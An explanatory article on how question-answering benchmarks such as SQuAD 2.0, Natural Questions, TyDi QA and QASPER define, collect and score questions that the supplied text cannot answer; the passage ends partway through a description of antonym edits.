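# Unanswerable Questions in Question-Answering Benchmarks: Annotation Rules and Their Effect on Scores

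## Questions a text cannot answer, and why benchmarks include them

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each paired with a text called its context. Researchers use the benchmark to compare the answers of people and computer models. A context may be one paragraph, a long document or a few passages from a search engine. In many benchmarks, some contexts do not contain the answer, and the correct response is to say so.

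SQuAD 2.0, the second version of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, includes a paragraph from Wikipedia's article on the Endangered Species Act. The paragraph lists the Migratory Bird Conservation Act of 1929, a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. One question about the paragraph is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph mentions the treaty but never names it. It does name a law a few words later, and *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) lists that name, "Bald Eagle Protection Act", as the question's plausible answer, which is a wrong answer in the context that is of the type the question asks for. The right output is the null answer, a label meaning "no answer in this context". A model abstains when it returns this label or writes that the text does not say.

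### Unanswerable from this text, or from any

A question is unanswerable if the supplied context does not answer it under the benchmark's rule, even if the answer is easy to find elsewhere. For example, a passage might mention a 1937 whaling treaty without naming it. The treaty presumably has a name, which a history of whaling would give.

Most of the unanswerable questions in MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of queries that people typed into the Bing search engine, seem to be of this kind. For each query, an assessor read about ten retrieved passages and either wrote an answer or marked the query "No Answer Present". In *On Survivorship Bias in MS MARCO*, Gupta and MacAvaney (2022) inspected 150 of the queries marked this way. Only 4 were ill-formed, and the assessor had overlooked an answer in another 20. The other 126 were sensible questions that the retrieved passages did not fully answer.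 They then took 50 of those 126, ran four other ranking models over the whole MS MARCO passage collection, and read each model's top ten results. They found an answer to 35 of the 50.

Other questions have no answer anywhere. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, manually examined 800 unanswerable questions and found both kinds. One query asks when the second season of the television series *This Is Us* came out on DVD. The date exists (September 11, 2018), but the paired Wikipedia article does not give it. Another asks which Harry Potter film came out in 2008, and none did. *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC* (2018) draws a similar distinction between "missing information", which could plausibly have been in the text, and "entity salad", a nonsensical jumble of names that no context could answer. A benchmark that uses the same null answer for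 both kinds tests two skills, noticing a gap in the text and noticing a fault in the question, and a single score does not measure them separately.

### Who may decline

Annotators, the people who label the data, may be allowed to mark a question as unanswerable, but whoever runs the test decides whether a model can do the same. In NewsQA, a set of questions about CNN articles, annotators could select a null answer when the article held too little information. But Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) ran their own experiments only on questions with an agreed answer, and left recognising unanswerable questions for future work.

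Some evaluations still exclude unanswerable questions. *TAEC* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses only the 847 questions annotated as answerable in MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark of questions about long documents. By contrast, *ChatQA* (2024) reports a test in which the instructions require the model to indicate when it can't find an answer in the context. The name of a benchmark in a results table therefore doesn't show whether the models faced any unanswerable questions or were told they could decline to answer.

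### Exact match and F1

Two measures recur throughout this literature. Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to a reference answer after light normalisation, such as ignoring capitals and punctuation. Word-level F1 gives partial credit for overlap. For one answer,

- precision = words shared with the reference ÷ words in the output,
- recall = words shared with the reference ÷ words in the reference,
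- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose the question had asked for the 1940 law, which the paragraph does name. The reference answer is "Bald Eagle Protection Act", and a model returns "Eagle Protection Act". All three output words appear in the reference, so precision is 3/3 = 1. The reference has four words, so recall is 3/4. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or about 0.86, while EM is 0. The score for a whole dataset is the average over its questions.

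Exact match (EM) can penalize good answers for their phrasing. Trischler and colleagues give the example of "1996" and "in 1996", which are equally correct but get an EM of 0 when one is the reference and the other the output. (They report an F1 of 0.5 for this pair, but the formula gives 0.67.) Four English speakers who answered 1,000 NewsQA questions averaged 0.694 F1 but only 0.465 EM, and Trischler and colleagues attribute the low figures partly to such differences in phrasing.

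SQuAD 2.0 scores an abstention on an unanswerable question as 1 and any other response as 0, under both EM and F1. Answering "Bald Eagle Protection Act" when asked for the name of the treaty therefore scores 0. A program that always abstains scores the share of unanswerable questions, which is 48.9% on the SQuAD 2.0 test set.

### What the guarantee of an answer allowed

In SQuAD 1.1, the earlier version of the dataset, every question had an answer in its paragraph. The task was span extraction, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) define in *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* as taking a question and a context of *n* words or symbols *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ and returning the continuous run *t*ᵢ, …, *t*ᵢ₊ₖ that answers the question. A system built to this definition must always return a run, so it ranks the possible runs and outputs the best one, however poorly the text supports it. As Rajpurkar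 and colleagues put it, a model need only "select the span that seems most related to the question", with no check that the text entails the answer.

On SQuAD, a system could often find the sentence containing the answer just by looking for the one most related to the question. Trischler and colleagues tested a method that scores each sentence by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight, and picks the sentence with the highest score. It found the sentence containing the answer for 79.4% of questions in SQuAD's development set (the portion researchers use for tuning), against 35.4% in NewsQA's. SQuAD's short paragraphs explain some of the gap, since there are fewer sentences to choose from. When Trischler and colleagues joined neighbouring SQuAD texts to make longer ones, accuracy fell but stayed well above the NewsQA figure.

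The treaty question shows the consequence. "1937" and "treaty" both occur in the sentence that lists the three measures, so word matching finds the right sentence. The question asks for a name, and the sentence contains the names of two laws. Up to this point, every step would have been good practice on SQuAD 1.1. The system must still check whether the text connects either name to the treaty, but a dataset in which every question has an answer never penalises it for skipping that check. For this purpose, the models that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested on SQuAD 2.0 had an extra output that estimated the probability that the question was unanswerable, and they abstained whenever it passed a threshold.

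### From newswire to retrieved passages

The null answer is older than SQuAD. In the question-answering track of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), systems searched a large collection for short snippets of text. In 2001, the track's third year, the organisers stopped guaranteeing that the collection contained an answer, and systems returned "NIL" when they judged that it did not. Ellen Voorhees wrote in her overview in NIST's *Proceedings* (2001) that this and other changes were meant to make the task more realistic and more difficult. According to NIST's *TREC 2001 QA Data* (2002), the questions came from the logs of two web search services and the documents were newspaper and newswire text, so there was little reason to expect the documents to answer every question.

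NIL was the accepted response to 49 questions. NIST's *Main Task* (2002) describes them as having no *known* correct answer in the documents. The word "known" matters because NIST's assessors had failed to find answers to a larger set of questions, and participants then found answers to some of them.

Two datasets revived the idea of including unanswerable questions in November 2016. Trischler and colleagues called the ability to recognise inadequate information important and overlooked, and for NewsQA they had people write questions after seeing only an article's headline and summary points. In *MS MARCO*, Nguyen, Rosenberg and colleagues (2016) argued that reading comprehension includes noticing when information is missing or conflicting. Unanswerable questions were not central to the first experiments on either dataset. They became central in 2018 with SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 unanswerable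 questions that crowdworkers wrote to resemble the answerable ones.

*QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018) collects questions through conversations between two crowdworkers. The student asks about a section of a Wikipedia article without being able to see it, and the teacher replies with an excerpt or "No answer". *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) pairs each of its real Google queries with a whole Wikipedia page. About half the queries had no labelled answer, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept them on purpose because they regard deciding whether to answer as a core part of the task. *TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to 11 languages. Clark and colleagues argue for including unanswerable questions because people who want to know something do not know where the answer is, or whether their question has one.

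Rajpurkar and colleagues added unanswerable questions to SQuAD 2.0 to catch systems that match a question to a passage without checking that the passage answers it. Natural Questions and TyDi QA were instead designed to use questions as people ask them, and many of those turned out to have no answer on the page.

Later datasets used longer contexts. *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (2021) introduced QASPER, which has questions about complete research papers in natural language processing (NLP). MMLongBench-Doc has questions about long documents that contain charts and images as well as text. Tests of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) followed, in which a language model answers from passages fetched by a search step. In these tests, whether a question is answerable can depend on the search engine. The *ChatQA* test, built on QuAC and a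 second set of dialogues called DoQA, therefore counts a question as answerable only if the search step fetched the correct context. Without this rule, a model would lose points for correctly reporting that the fetched passages don't contain the answer.

### How many questions are unanswerable

The shares run from about a tenth to well over half.

| Dataset | Source of questions | Context | Share unanswerable | Figures from |
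|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA (2016) | Crowdworkers who saw a headline and summary points | One CNN article | 9.5%, plus 4.5% without agreement | Trischler and colleagues |
| MS MARCO (2016) | Bing queries | About 10 web passages | 38% in training, 45% in development | Gupta and MacAvaney |
| SQuAD 2.0 (2018) | Crowdworkers who saw the paragraph | One Wikipedia paragraph | 33% in training, 50% in development, 49% in test | Rajpurkar and colleagues |
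| QuAC (2018) | Crowdworkers who could not see the text | One Wikipedia section, about 400 tokens (words and punctuation marks) | 20% | Choi and colleagues |
| Natural Questions (2019) | Google queries of eight words or more | One Wikipedia page, about 131 paragraphs | 51% | Kwiatkowski and colleagues; paragraphs from Asai and Choi |
| TyDi QA (2020) | Speakers of 11 languages who did not know the answer | One Wikipedia article, about 41 paragraphs | 60% in training; 46–82% across languages | Asai and Choi; range from Clark and colleagues |
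| QASPER (2021) | Readers of NLP papers | One research paper | 10% of answers (810 of 7,993) | *Detect, Retrieve, Comprehend* |
| MMLongBench-Doc (2024) | Annotators | One long document | 22% (244 of 1,091) | Answerable count (847) from Wu and colleagues |

The percentages don't all measure the same thing. The QASPER figure, from *Detect, Retrieve, Comprehend* (2022), is a share of answers. The share of questions may differ because 44% of QASPER's questions have more than one annotated answer. The 51% for Natural Questions includes questions that annotators rejected as bad before they saw the page. According to Asai and Choi, these make up 14% of the dataset.

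In some benchmarks, design decisions affect the share of unanswerable questions. Half of the questions in SQuAD 2.0's development and test sets are unanswerable because Rajpurkar and colleagues removed the articles for which they had collected no unanswerable questions. They kept such articles in the training set (157 of 442). QuAC's share, 20%, was limited by a rule that ended a dialogue once the student had asked more than two unanswerable questions.

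In MS MARCO, the share of unanswerable queries depends on how much text the assessors read. Gupta and MacAvaney simulated shallower reading by keeping only the answers found in the first few passages. Of roughly 101,000 development queries, 55,542 have an answer when all the passages count, and 8,192 do when only the top passage counts. Reading only the top passage would therefore raise the unanswerable share from 45% to about 92%. The 92% is rough because the simulation assumes that assessors always credited the highest-ranked passage with a valid answer. Going beyond the ninth passage still added 4,233 answered queries, so if the assessors had read twenty passages, MS MARCO would have had fewer unanswerable questions for the same set of queries.

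## Writing the rule for what counts as unanswerable

The share of questions labeled unanswerable depends on the wording of the rule as well as on the amount of text. Two annotators can label the same question differently after reading the same page if one must find the answer in a single paragraph and the other may combine facts from several.

CoQA and PrivacyQA are also useful for comparing rules, along with SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions, TyDi QA, QuAC and QASPER. For *CoQA*, Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018) paired crowdworkers to discuss a passage that both could see, with one asking questions and the other answering. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) presents PrivacyQA, a dataset of questions about the privacy policies of mobile apps. According to *Privacy Policy Question Answering Assistant* (2021), crowdworkers wrote the questions without having to read the policies, and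 annotators with legal training then marked the relevant parts of each policy.

| Dataset | What the annotator does | Where the answer may lie |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Writes questions "impossible to answer based on the paragraph alone"; other workers highlight an answer or mark the question unanswerable | The one paragraph |
| Natural Questions | Selects the earliest part of the page that lets a reader "completely infer the answer", or marks "no answer" | One paragraph, table, list or list item |
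| TyDi QA | Selects the best passage, or indicates that no answer is possible or that no single passage is satisfactory | One paragraph |
| QuAC | Selects one continuous excerpt of at most 30 tokens, or marks "No answer" | One excerpt |
| CoQA | Highlights supporting text and edits it into a short answer, or gives "unknown" and highlights nothing | One highlighted stretch of text |
| QASPER | Decides whether the paper answers the question, then selects the smallest set of evidence | Any paragraphs, tables and figures |
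| PrivacyQA | Marks parts of the policy as relevant or irrelevant | Any number of sentences |

Natural Questions annotators use "no answer" when the page lacks the information, or when the page has it but no single paragraph, table or list contains all of it. A "no answer" label therefore doesn't show that the page lacks the information. The same is true of TyDi QA.

Both datasets also have two levels of answer. If annotators find a suitable paragraph (called the long answer in Natural Questions), they then look inside it for a short answer, such as a name, and may find none. Kwiatkowski and colleagues report that annotators identified a short answer, or a yes or no, for only 36% of the questions. The unanswerable share of Natural Questions is 51% if any suitable paragraph counts as an answer, but 64% if only a short answer or a yes or no counts.

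PrivacyQA's annotators judge whether sentences in a privacy policy are relevant to a question, which is a weaker requirement than answering it. If a user asks whether an app sells location data, a sentence saying that the app collects location data is relevant but doesn't answer the question. A policy with no relevant sentences doesn't answer the question, but a policy with some might not either.

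### Sufficient context

Sufficient context is a criterion for retrieval-augmented generation, where it's useful to know whether the retrieved passages are good enough before anyone has a reference answer. A question *Q* paired with a context *C* has sufficient context if and only if some answer *A′* is plausible for *Q* given the information in *C*.

An entailment test instead checks whether *C* supports the statement that a known answer *A* is the answer to *Q*. Suppose someone asks who runs a company, the reference answer is the new chief executive, and the fetched article names the old one because it predates the appointment. The article doesn't entail the reference answer, so the question is unanswerable under a rule based on entailment. But the context is sufficient, because a reader can get an answer from it, though an outdated one.

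The definition needs no reference answer, so it works on new questions from users, and mistakes in a benchmark's reference answers don't affect the labels. However, a context can count as sufficient even if it supports a false answer. A model that reads such a context correctly can still be marked wrong because its answer doesn't match the reference.

"Plausible" has a narrower meaning here than in SQuAD 2.0. SQuAD 2.0 treats "Bald Eagle Protection Act" as a plausible answer to the question about the 1937 treaty because it is a name of roughly the right type. That match doesn't make the context sufficient, because nothing in the paragraph connects the name to the treaty.

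Three remarks refine the definition:

- **Multi-step inference.** The context can be sufficient even if no sentence states the answer. If one passage says that Ali lives with his sister and another says that she lives in Lyon, a reader can work out which city Ali lives in.
- **Ambiguous questions.** The context must allow a reader to tell the possible meanings apart and must answer the question once its meaning is clear. If two people called Mia appear in the passages, "What sport does Mia play?" has sufficient context when the passages identify each Mia and give her sport.
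- **Ambiguous contexts.** If the context supports several answers, it must also contain enough information to choose between them. Otherwise it is insufficient, even if one of the answers is correct.

The standard example of an ambiguous context is "Ali lives in Paris", paired with the question "What country does Ali live in?" The context is insufficient because Paris could be the city in France or the one in Texas, and nothing in the context favors either, although most people would answer France. If the context also says that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, it becomes sufficient, since no train runs from Texas to Marseille.

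The remark on ambiguous contexts makes the criterion stricter than the bare definition, which might seem to accept "Ali lives in Paris" on its own because "France" is a plausible answer. Annotators also need background knowledge to apply the criterion. They must know about Paris, Texas, to see the problem, and where Marseille is to see that the extra sentence resolves the ambiguity. An annotator who has never heard of the Texan city would call the original context sufficient. The criterion is also hard to apply consistently, since many places and people share names and annotators can't check them all.

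### Inference and background knowledge

CoQA's answerers often inferred answers that the passage did not state. In one passage, someone "dropped his feet with the lithe softness of a cat", and the question is whether he was loud and boisterous. Reddy and colleagues treat this as answerable by combining the text with world knowledge. They examined 150 questions from the development set and put 27.2% in the same category as this one, where the supporting text neither shares a content word with the question nor paraphrases it.

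Some of CoQA's inferences are doubtful. A passage on the history of anthropology lists several societies, including the American Anthropological Association, and says "The majority of these were evolutionist." When asked whether the American association was evolutionist, the answerer said yes. That is a reasonable guess, but the passage names the Berlin society as an exception, and the American one could be another. An annotator following the Natural Questions rule should mark "no answer", because a reader can't completely infer a yes or a no from the passage.

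In a QuAC dialogue about Daffy Duck, the teacher's excerpts say that Daffy first appeared in *Porky's Duck Hunt*, where he was barely more than an unnamed bit player. The student then asks who the star was, and the teacher marks "No answer". A reader could correctly guess from the title that it was Porky, and CoQA's answerers might well have accepted that guess.

A rule can't ban all background knowledge. Another CoQA question asks whether a character called Joey is male or female, and the only evidence is the word "him". If annotators couldn't use this kind of knowledge, almost no question would be answerable. But people know different things, so the more outside knowledge a rule allows, the more the label depends on who is annotating. One workable compromise is to allow knowledge of the language and everyday facts, but require the text to supply the particular fact the question asks for.

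Questions about something the text never mentions are harder to classify. In QASPER, 3.0% of the answerable cases have the answer "No" and no evidence, because the answer is inferred from the paper not mentioning something. Suppose a reader asks whether the researchers tested their system on a second language, and the paper reports tests only on English. "No" is a sensible answer because people who run an extra experiment usually report it. The same reasoning fails for a short news article, which leaves out most of what happened. A rule that allows "No" when the text doesn't mention something should therefore apply only to things that type of text would normally mention.

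### A true answer that is missing from the text

One SQuAD 2.0 example from Rajpurkar and colleagues pairs the question "Who discovered Y. pestis?" with a paragraph reporting that researchers in 2011 traced the Black Death to a variant of that bacterium. Alexandre Yersin discovered it in 1894, but the question is unanswerable because his name isn't in the paragraph. CoQA applies the same rule to a passage that describes New Jersey as the 11th-most populous state but doesn't give its population. The answer to "How many people live there?" is "unknown", although many readers could say about nine million.

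This convention ensures that the benchmark tests reading. Without it, a model could score well by recalling facts and ignoring the text, and nobody could check its answers against the passage. But someone who asks who discovered the plague bacterium presumably wants the answer, and under this convention a model that correctly names Yersin scores zero. The question's wording doesn't restrict the answer to the passage. Adding "according to the paragraph", or an instruction to use only the supplied text, would make the question consistent with its "unanswerable" label.

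### Partial answers

One Natural Questions query about the difference between a Bernese mountain dog and a Swiss mountain dog is paired with the Wikipedia article on the Bernese. Such an article can describe the Bernese well without giving enough information to compare the two. The rule's phrase "completely infer" excludes partial answers like this.

In practice the boundary was less sharp. Kwiatkowski and three co-authors, who had prepared the annotation guidelines, reviewed a sample of the answers that annotators had selected. Many were good but open to "some small doubt or quibble", so they created a category called "correct (but debatable)", which held 31% of the long answers they reviewed. Kwiatkowski and colleagues consider these answers useful to a person asking the question, but they say an annotator would be justified in either marking such an answer or leaving it out, so their rule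 permits both labels for many questions.

A benchmark also has to decide how to treat partial answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 datasets to test whether language models abstain when they should. Its definition of abstention includes detailed responses that answer only part of the question. A model asked about two dogs would count as abstaining if it described the Bernese and said it had no information on the other dog. This seems right for a conversation, where the user benefits from the half that is available. But it doesn't work in a benchmark such as SQuAD 2.0, where the output must be either a piece of the paragraph or the null answer.

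A strict rule is easier to apply and discourages half-answers that look complete, but a lenient rule keeps information that people would want. The benchmark's designers could also add a third label for partial answers and decide separately how to score it.

### Evidence in several places, and in tables

QASPER annotators could select evidence paragraphs from anywhere in a paper. Among answers with text-only evidence, 55.5% drew on more than one paragraph. Annotators had to choose the smallest sufficient set, so a one-paragraph rule would have turned roughly half of that group into null answers.

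The one-paragraph rule is practical because an annotator can check a single paragraph quickly, and a model that has to pick one is easy to score. But it makes some ordinary questions unanswerable. Asai and Choi give the example "how many states in india have at least one international border", which requires combining facts from different places, and a Korean question asking which *Doctor Who* series had the highest ratings, which requires a comparison. They argue that requiring a single extracted passage limits how many of a dataset's questions can be answered, and that models should be allowed to write answers based on the whole document, though they acknowledge that free-form answers are harder to score.

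Tables raise a similar problem. They make up 19% of the long answers in Natural Questions. Clark and colleagues removed tables, long lists and infoboxes (the fact panels beside Wikipedia articles) from TyDi QA to keep the focus on understanding text in many languages. A question is therefore labeled unanswerable if the remaining text doesn't answer it, and Asai and Choi later found answers to some of these questions in the removed material.

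The annotator and the model must have the same material, whatever the rule allows. QASPER's annotators saw the figures and tables, but the models in *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* could read only text. A question whose answer is in a table would have been answerable only for the annotator. The researchers therefore excluded the 13% of questions that needed tables or figures from their experiments.

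### Contradictory evidence

Suppose an article's opening paragraph says a bridge opened in 1932, but a later paragraph says 1934. None of the instructions in the table addresses this directly, but some still lead to an answer. Natural Questions annotators select the earliest element that answers the question, which gives 1932. QASPER annotators choose the evidence that best answers the question and prefer the earlier paragraph when several are equally good, which also points to 1932. Neither instruction gives annotators a way to record the conflict.

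Under the sufficient-context criterion, an article that gives two dates for an opening is insufficient unless something in it shows which date is right, such as a note that the opening was postponed. This avoids rewarding a model for a guess and is appropriate when the two statements are equally credible. But it would be too strict for retrieved web pages, where one page with an error could make a well-documented fact unanswerable. A null answer also doesn't test whether a model notices the conflict, because the output is the same for two dates as for none. A separate label for conflicting evidence would test this.

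### False presuppositions

A presupposition is something a question takes for granted. According to the SQuAD 2.0 paragraph on the Endangered Species Act, there was little opposition to the later laws, but one of its questions is "Which laws faced significant opposition?" In another paragraph, Union troops returned to Jacksonville and held the city for the rest of the American Civil War, but the question is which battle they left "for good" after. Both questions have presuppositions that conflict with their paragraphs, and SQuAD 2.0 labels both unanswerable.

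In these cases, a helpful person would reply that the later laws met little opposition, or that the troops never left for good, and could point to the sentence in the text that says so. The null answer discards this correction and treats a question whose premise the text contradicts the same as one the text doesn't address. The alternative is to count the question as answerable and make the correction the reference answer. That is closer to what a person asking the question needs, but a model limited to copying a span can't always express a correction, and someone has to judge whether a free-form correction is good enough.

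In Natural Questions, two questions with false presuppositions can get different labels depending on what the annotator knows. Annotators reject a question as "bad" if it depends on a clearly false presupposition, but they decide this before seeing the page, so they can catch only presuppositions they already know to be false. An annotator who doesn't remember that no *Harry Potter* film came out in 2008 will accept the question about that year's film, open the article, find no such film and mark "no answer".

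### Ambiguous and opinion-seeking questions

Clark and colleagues give the example "What is sugar made from?" The person asking might want a chemical formula or the names of plants. If the article mentions sugar cane and sugar beet but no chemistry, the question is answerable only if the person wants the names of plants.

Under the Natural Questions rule, annotators reject ambiguous questions as bad before seeing the page, even if the page would have cleared up the ambiguity. Under the sufficient-context criterion, the context can make an ambiguous question answerable. For example, an article that explains both what sugar is chemically and which plants it comes from would be sufficient for either reading of the sugar question.

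A more generous rule would accept an answer to any reasonable reading. This would suit a search engine, since the user can see which reading the answer assumes, but it rewards models that fail to detect the ambiguity. Asai and Choi found that small edits could fix many ambiguous or badly formed questions, and recommend that annotators edit the question or ask for clarification instead of just marking it. This saves questions that would otherwise be wasted, but a dataset of edited questions is less representative of what people type. Some questions also can't be repaired without the person who asked them. For example, only the person who asked "Where is turkey commodity largely produced in our country" knows which country is meant.

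Opinion-seeking questions get similar treatment. Natural Questions annotators reject them, and Clark and colleagues discouraged TyDi QA's question writers from asking questions such as "What is the best kind of gum?" The usual reason is that these questions have no factual answer. But a text can report an opinion, and readers can check whether it does. If an article quotes a panel of tasters who preferred spearmint, "Which gum did the tasters prefer?" is answerable. A rule could allow the original question too, if the answer says whose opinion it is.

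### One label or several reasons

A single null answer covers all of these cases, and several researchers have tried to separate them. *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC* has five categories: missing information, entity salad, false premise, topic error and content negation. Asking how many earthquakes occur in California when the article is about Southern California is a topic error. "Who didn't cause the dissolution of the Holy Roman Empire?" is an example of content negation, and almost any name is a correct answer to it. Asai and Choi have six categories, including one for questions that need evidence from several places and one for annotators' mistakes.

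Kirichenko and colleagues group their datasets into six scenarios in which a model should abstain. They designed the scheme for questions to language models in general, so only part of it covers questions about a supplied text.

| Scenario | Why the model should abstain | Does it concern a supplied text? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | No documented, commonly agreed answer exists, and further details would not help | No |
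| False premise | The question rests on a false statement | Sometimes, if the text refutes the statement |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training | No, it depends on the training data |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal viewpoint or experience | No, although a text may report someone's view |
| Underspecified context | The context lacks key details and would answer the question if it had them | Yes, by definition |
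| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the user meant | Not by definition, although a text may settle the meaning |

Underspecified context is the scenario closest to the rule in SQuAD 2.0. To create more examples of it, Kirichenko and colleagues took mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question, including the figures needed to solve them. The stale scenario is the furthest from that rule. For FreshQA, one of the 20 datasets, the researchers count a question as unanswerable if the correct answer has changed since the latest knowledge cut-off among the models. The same question's label can therefore change when someone tests a newer model. The question would be answerable if the model also received an up-to-date article.

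The main argument for recording why a question is unanswerable is that different reasons call for different responses. A system can search again if information is missing, ask what the user meant if the question is ambiguous, or correct the premise if it is false.

The argument against such categories is that they are difficult to apply. Kirichenko and colleagues describe their scenarios as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. In one of their examples, someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has a prescription for 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. The user's message is both the question and the only context, so the weight is missing from both. When Asai and Choi sorted 100 Natural Questions examples by cause, they agreed on only about 70% before discussing their differences. After the discussion, agreement on new examples rose above 90%, so the difficulty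 is manageable, but annotators need extra training and time.

Annotators can combine the two approaches by first deciding whether the text answers the question, then giving a reason only if it doesn't. A simple score needs only the first decision, so disagreements about the reason don't affect it. Researchers can merge detailed labels later, whereas splitting a single label means reading all the texts again. If the budget is too small to label every reason, labelling a random sample of the null answers still gives a rough idea of how common each reason is.

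### One question under three rules

Suppose a document has two paragraphs. According to the first, the British Railways Board published *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* in 1991. According to the second, which doesn't mention the guide, the Board operated from 1963 to 2001. The question is "In what year did the guide's publisher cease to exist?" Then someone adds a third paragraph, which gives 1999 as the Board's last year.

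| Rule | Label with two paragraphs | Label with the conflicting third paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | No answer: no single paragraph both identifies the publisher and gives the year | No answer, for the same reason |
| QASPER | Answerable: 2001, with both paragraphs as evidence | Probably still 2001, since annotators prefer earlier paragraphs |
| Sufficient context | Sufficient: the two facts together give 2001 | Insufficient: the text supports two years and gives no way to choose |

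With two paragraphs, every rule except the Natural Questions one makes the question answerable, but with three, only the QASPER rule does. Layout also matters, because joining the original two paragraphs into one would make the question answerable under the Natural Questions rule too, without changing the facts.

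## Obtaining questions that the text does not answer

Once the designers of a benchmark have a rule for which questions count as unanswerable, they need questions that meet it. These come from four main sources, and each tends to produce a different kind of fault.

| Source | Example | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| People write unanswerable questions on purpose | SQuAD 2.0 | The writers see the text, so many questions are ones that only a person who had read it would ask |
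| Real queries paired with a document | Natural Questions, TyDi QA | The query is badly formed, or the document is about something else |
| Automatic pairing or editing of answerable questions | Extra training data for SQuAD 2.0 | The text still answers the new question, or a model can easily recognise the change |
| Removal of the evidence from an answerable item | MuSiQue's full version | Some evidence survives, or the removal leaves a visible gap |

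### SQuAD 2.0's writing task

Rajpurkar and colleagues hired workers through the crowdsourcing platform Daemo. Each task covered a whole article from SQuAD 1.1. For every paragraph, the worker wrote up to five questions that were impossible to answer from that paragraph alone. Each question had to mention people, places or things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible answer, which the worker highlighted after typing the question.

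Unanswerable questions must be on topic, and the paragraph must contain a plausible answer, so that programs can't identify these questions with simple checks. A program can reject an off-topic question by counting the words it shares with the paragraph. If a question asks for a company and the paragraph names none, a program can reject it by looking for names of the right type. In an earlier dataset, 65% of the automatically generated unanswerable questions had no plausible answer, which made them easy to identify.

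The workers also saw the answerable SQuAD 1.1 questions about each paragraph, so that they would write in the same style. The tutorial showed them how to alter an answerable question. In the example, the passage quotes the United Nations Development Programme's description of decentralisation, and the original question asks what decentralisation is according to the Programme. The altered question replaces the Programme with the local government. The passage mentions local government but doesn't give its description of decentralisation, and the plausible answer is the Programme's description.

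Rajpurkar and colleagues recommended spending 7 minutes on each paragraph and paid $10.50 an hour, which is about $1.23 a paragraph, or 25 cents a question for a worker who wrote five questions. They removed the questions of any worker who had written 25 or fewer on an article, because people who had trouble understanding the task tended to quit partway through. This filter is crude because it would also discard the work of a careful person who wrote one good question for each paragraph of a 25-paragraph article.

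To see what the workers had produced, Rajpurkar and colleagues read 100 unanswerable questions from the development set.

| Type | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Negation added or removed | The text says hospital pharmacies outsource high-risk preparations; the question asks which functions they have never outsourced | 9% |
| Antonym | The text says an extinction let the rainforest spread; the question asks which extinction led to its decline | 20% |
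| Entity swap (a name, number or date) | The text gives a sea-level projection from the Third Assessment Report; the question asks for the one in the fourth | 21% |
| Mutual exclusion | The text says BSkyB waived a charge for subscribers with two or more premium channels; the question asks what it gave away unconditionally | 15% |
| Impossible condition | The question asks after which battle Union troops left Jacksonville for good, but they came back and stayed | 4% |
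| Other cases where the text implies no answer | The question asks who discovered *Y. pestis* | 24% |
| Answerable after all | | 7% |

Negations, antonyms and entity swaps make up half of the sample. These questions often look like answerable ones with a single detail changed, which is what the tutorial taught.

People who can't see the text ask different questions from people who can. *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC* reports that 71.2% of a sample of QuAC's unanswerable questions ask for information that could plausibly have been in the text. The figure for SQuAD 2.0 is 16.1%, and another 21.3% of its questions are entity salad, nonsensical combinations of names. Some of SQuAD 2.0's questions are unlikely to come from anyone who didn't already know the paragraph well. SQuAD 2.0 therefore tests whether a model reads closely, but its mix of questions is a poor guide to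 what users ask.

The plausible answers seem to have worked as distractors. When the models answered an unanswerable question on the development set, their output exactly matched the plausible answer 49% to 55% of the time, compared with 46% for people.

### Comparing human-written and automatic questions

Writing more than 50,000 questions by hand is expensive, so Rajpurkar and colleagues checked whether two cheaper methods would have been just as good. One pairs an existing question with a different paragraph from the same article, chosen because it shares words with the question. The other edits an existing question by rule, replacing names and numbers with similar ones, and nouns and adjectives with antonyms.

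Three systems were trained on each kind of data and tested on the same kind. Every test set had the same answerable questions, with roughly one unanswerable question for each. The scores are F1 on the development set.

| System | Paired by word overlap | Edited by rule | Written by people (SQuAD 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF-No-Answer | 76.6 | 84.8 | 62.6 |
| DocumentQA | 79.2 | 84.8 | 64.8 |
| DocumentQA with ELMo word representations | 83.0 | 89.6 | 67.6 |

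These systems date from 2018, and their scores are now only of historical interest, but the gaps between the columns are still informative. The best system scored 15.4 points lower on the human-written questions than on the paired ones, and 22.0 points lower than on the edited ones. Wrong labels can't explain much of these gaps. If the human-written questions make up half of the test and 7% of them are really answerable, the errors would lower a perfect system's score by about 3.5 points.

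The two kinds of automatic questions were easier for different reasons. An article has a limited number of paragraphs, so even the paragraph that best matched a question was often not very relevant to it. The edited questions were relevant, but they all followed the same few rules, and the systems were trained on thousands of examples of them.

### Antonym and entity edits

Later work improved on these rules. Gautam, Zhang and Klakow (2023), in *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English*, use two kinds of edit to produce additional training data:

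- **Antonym edit.** A program replaces one noun, adjective or verb with its antonym. If several versions are possible, it keeps the one that a language model finds most natural. "When did Beyonce start becoming popular?" becomes "When did Beyonce start becoming unpopular?"
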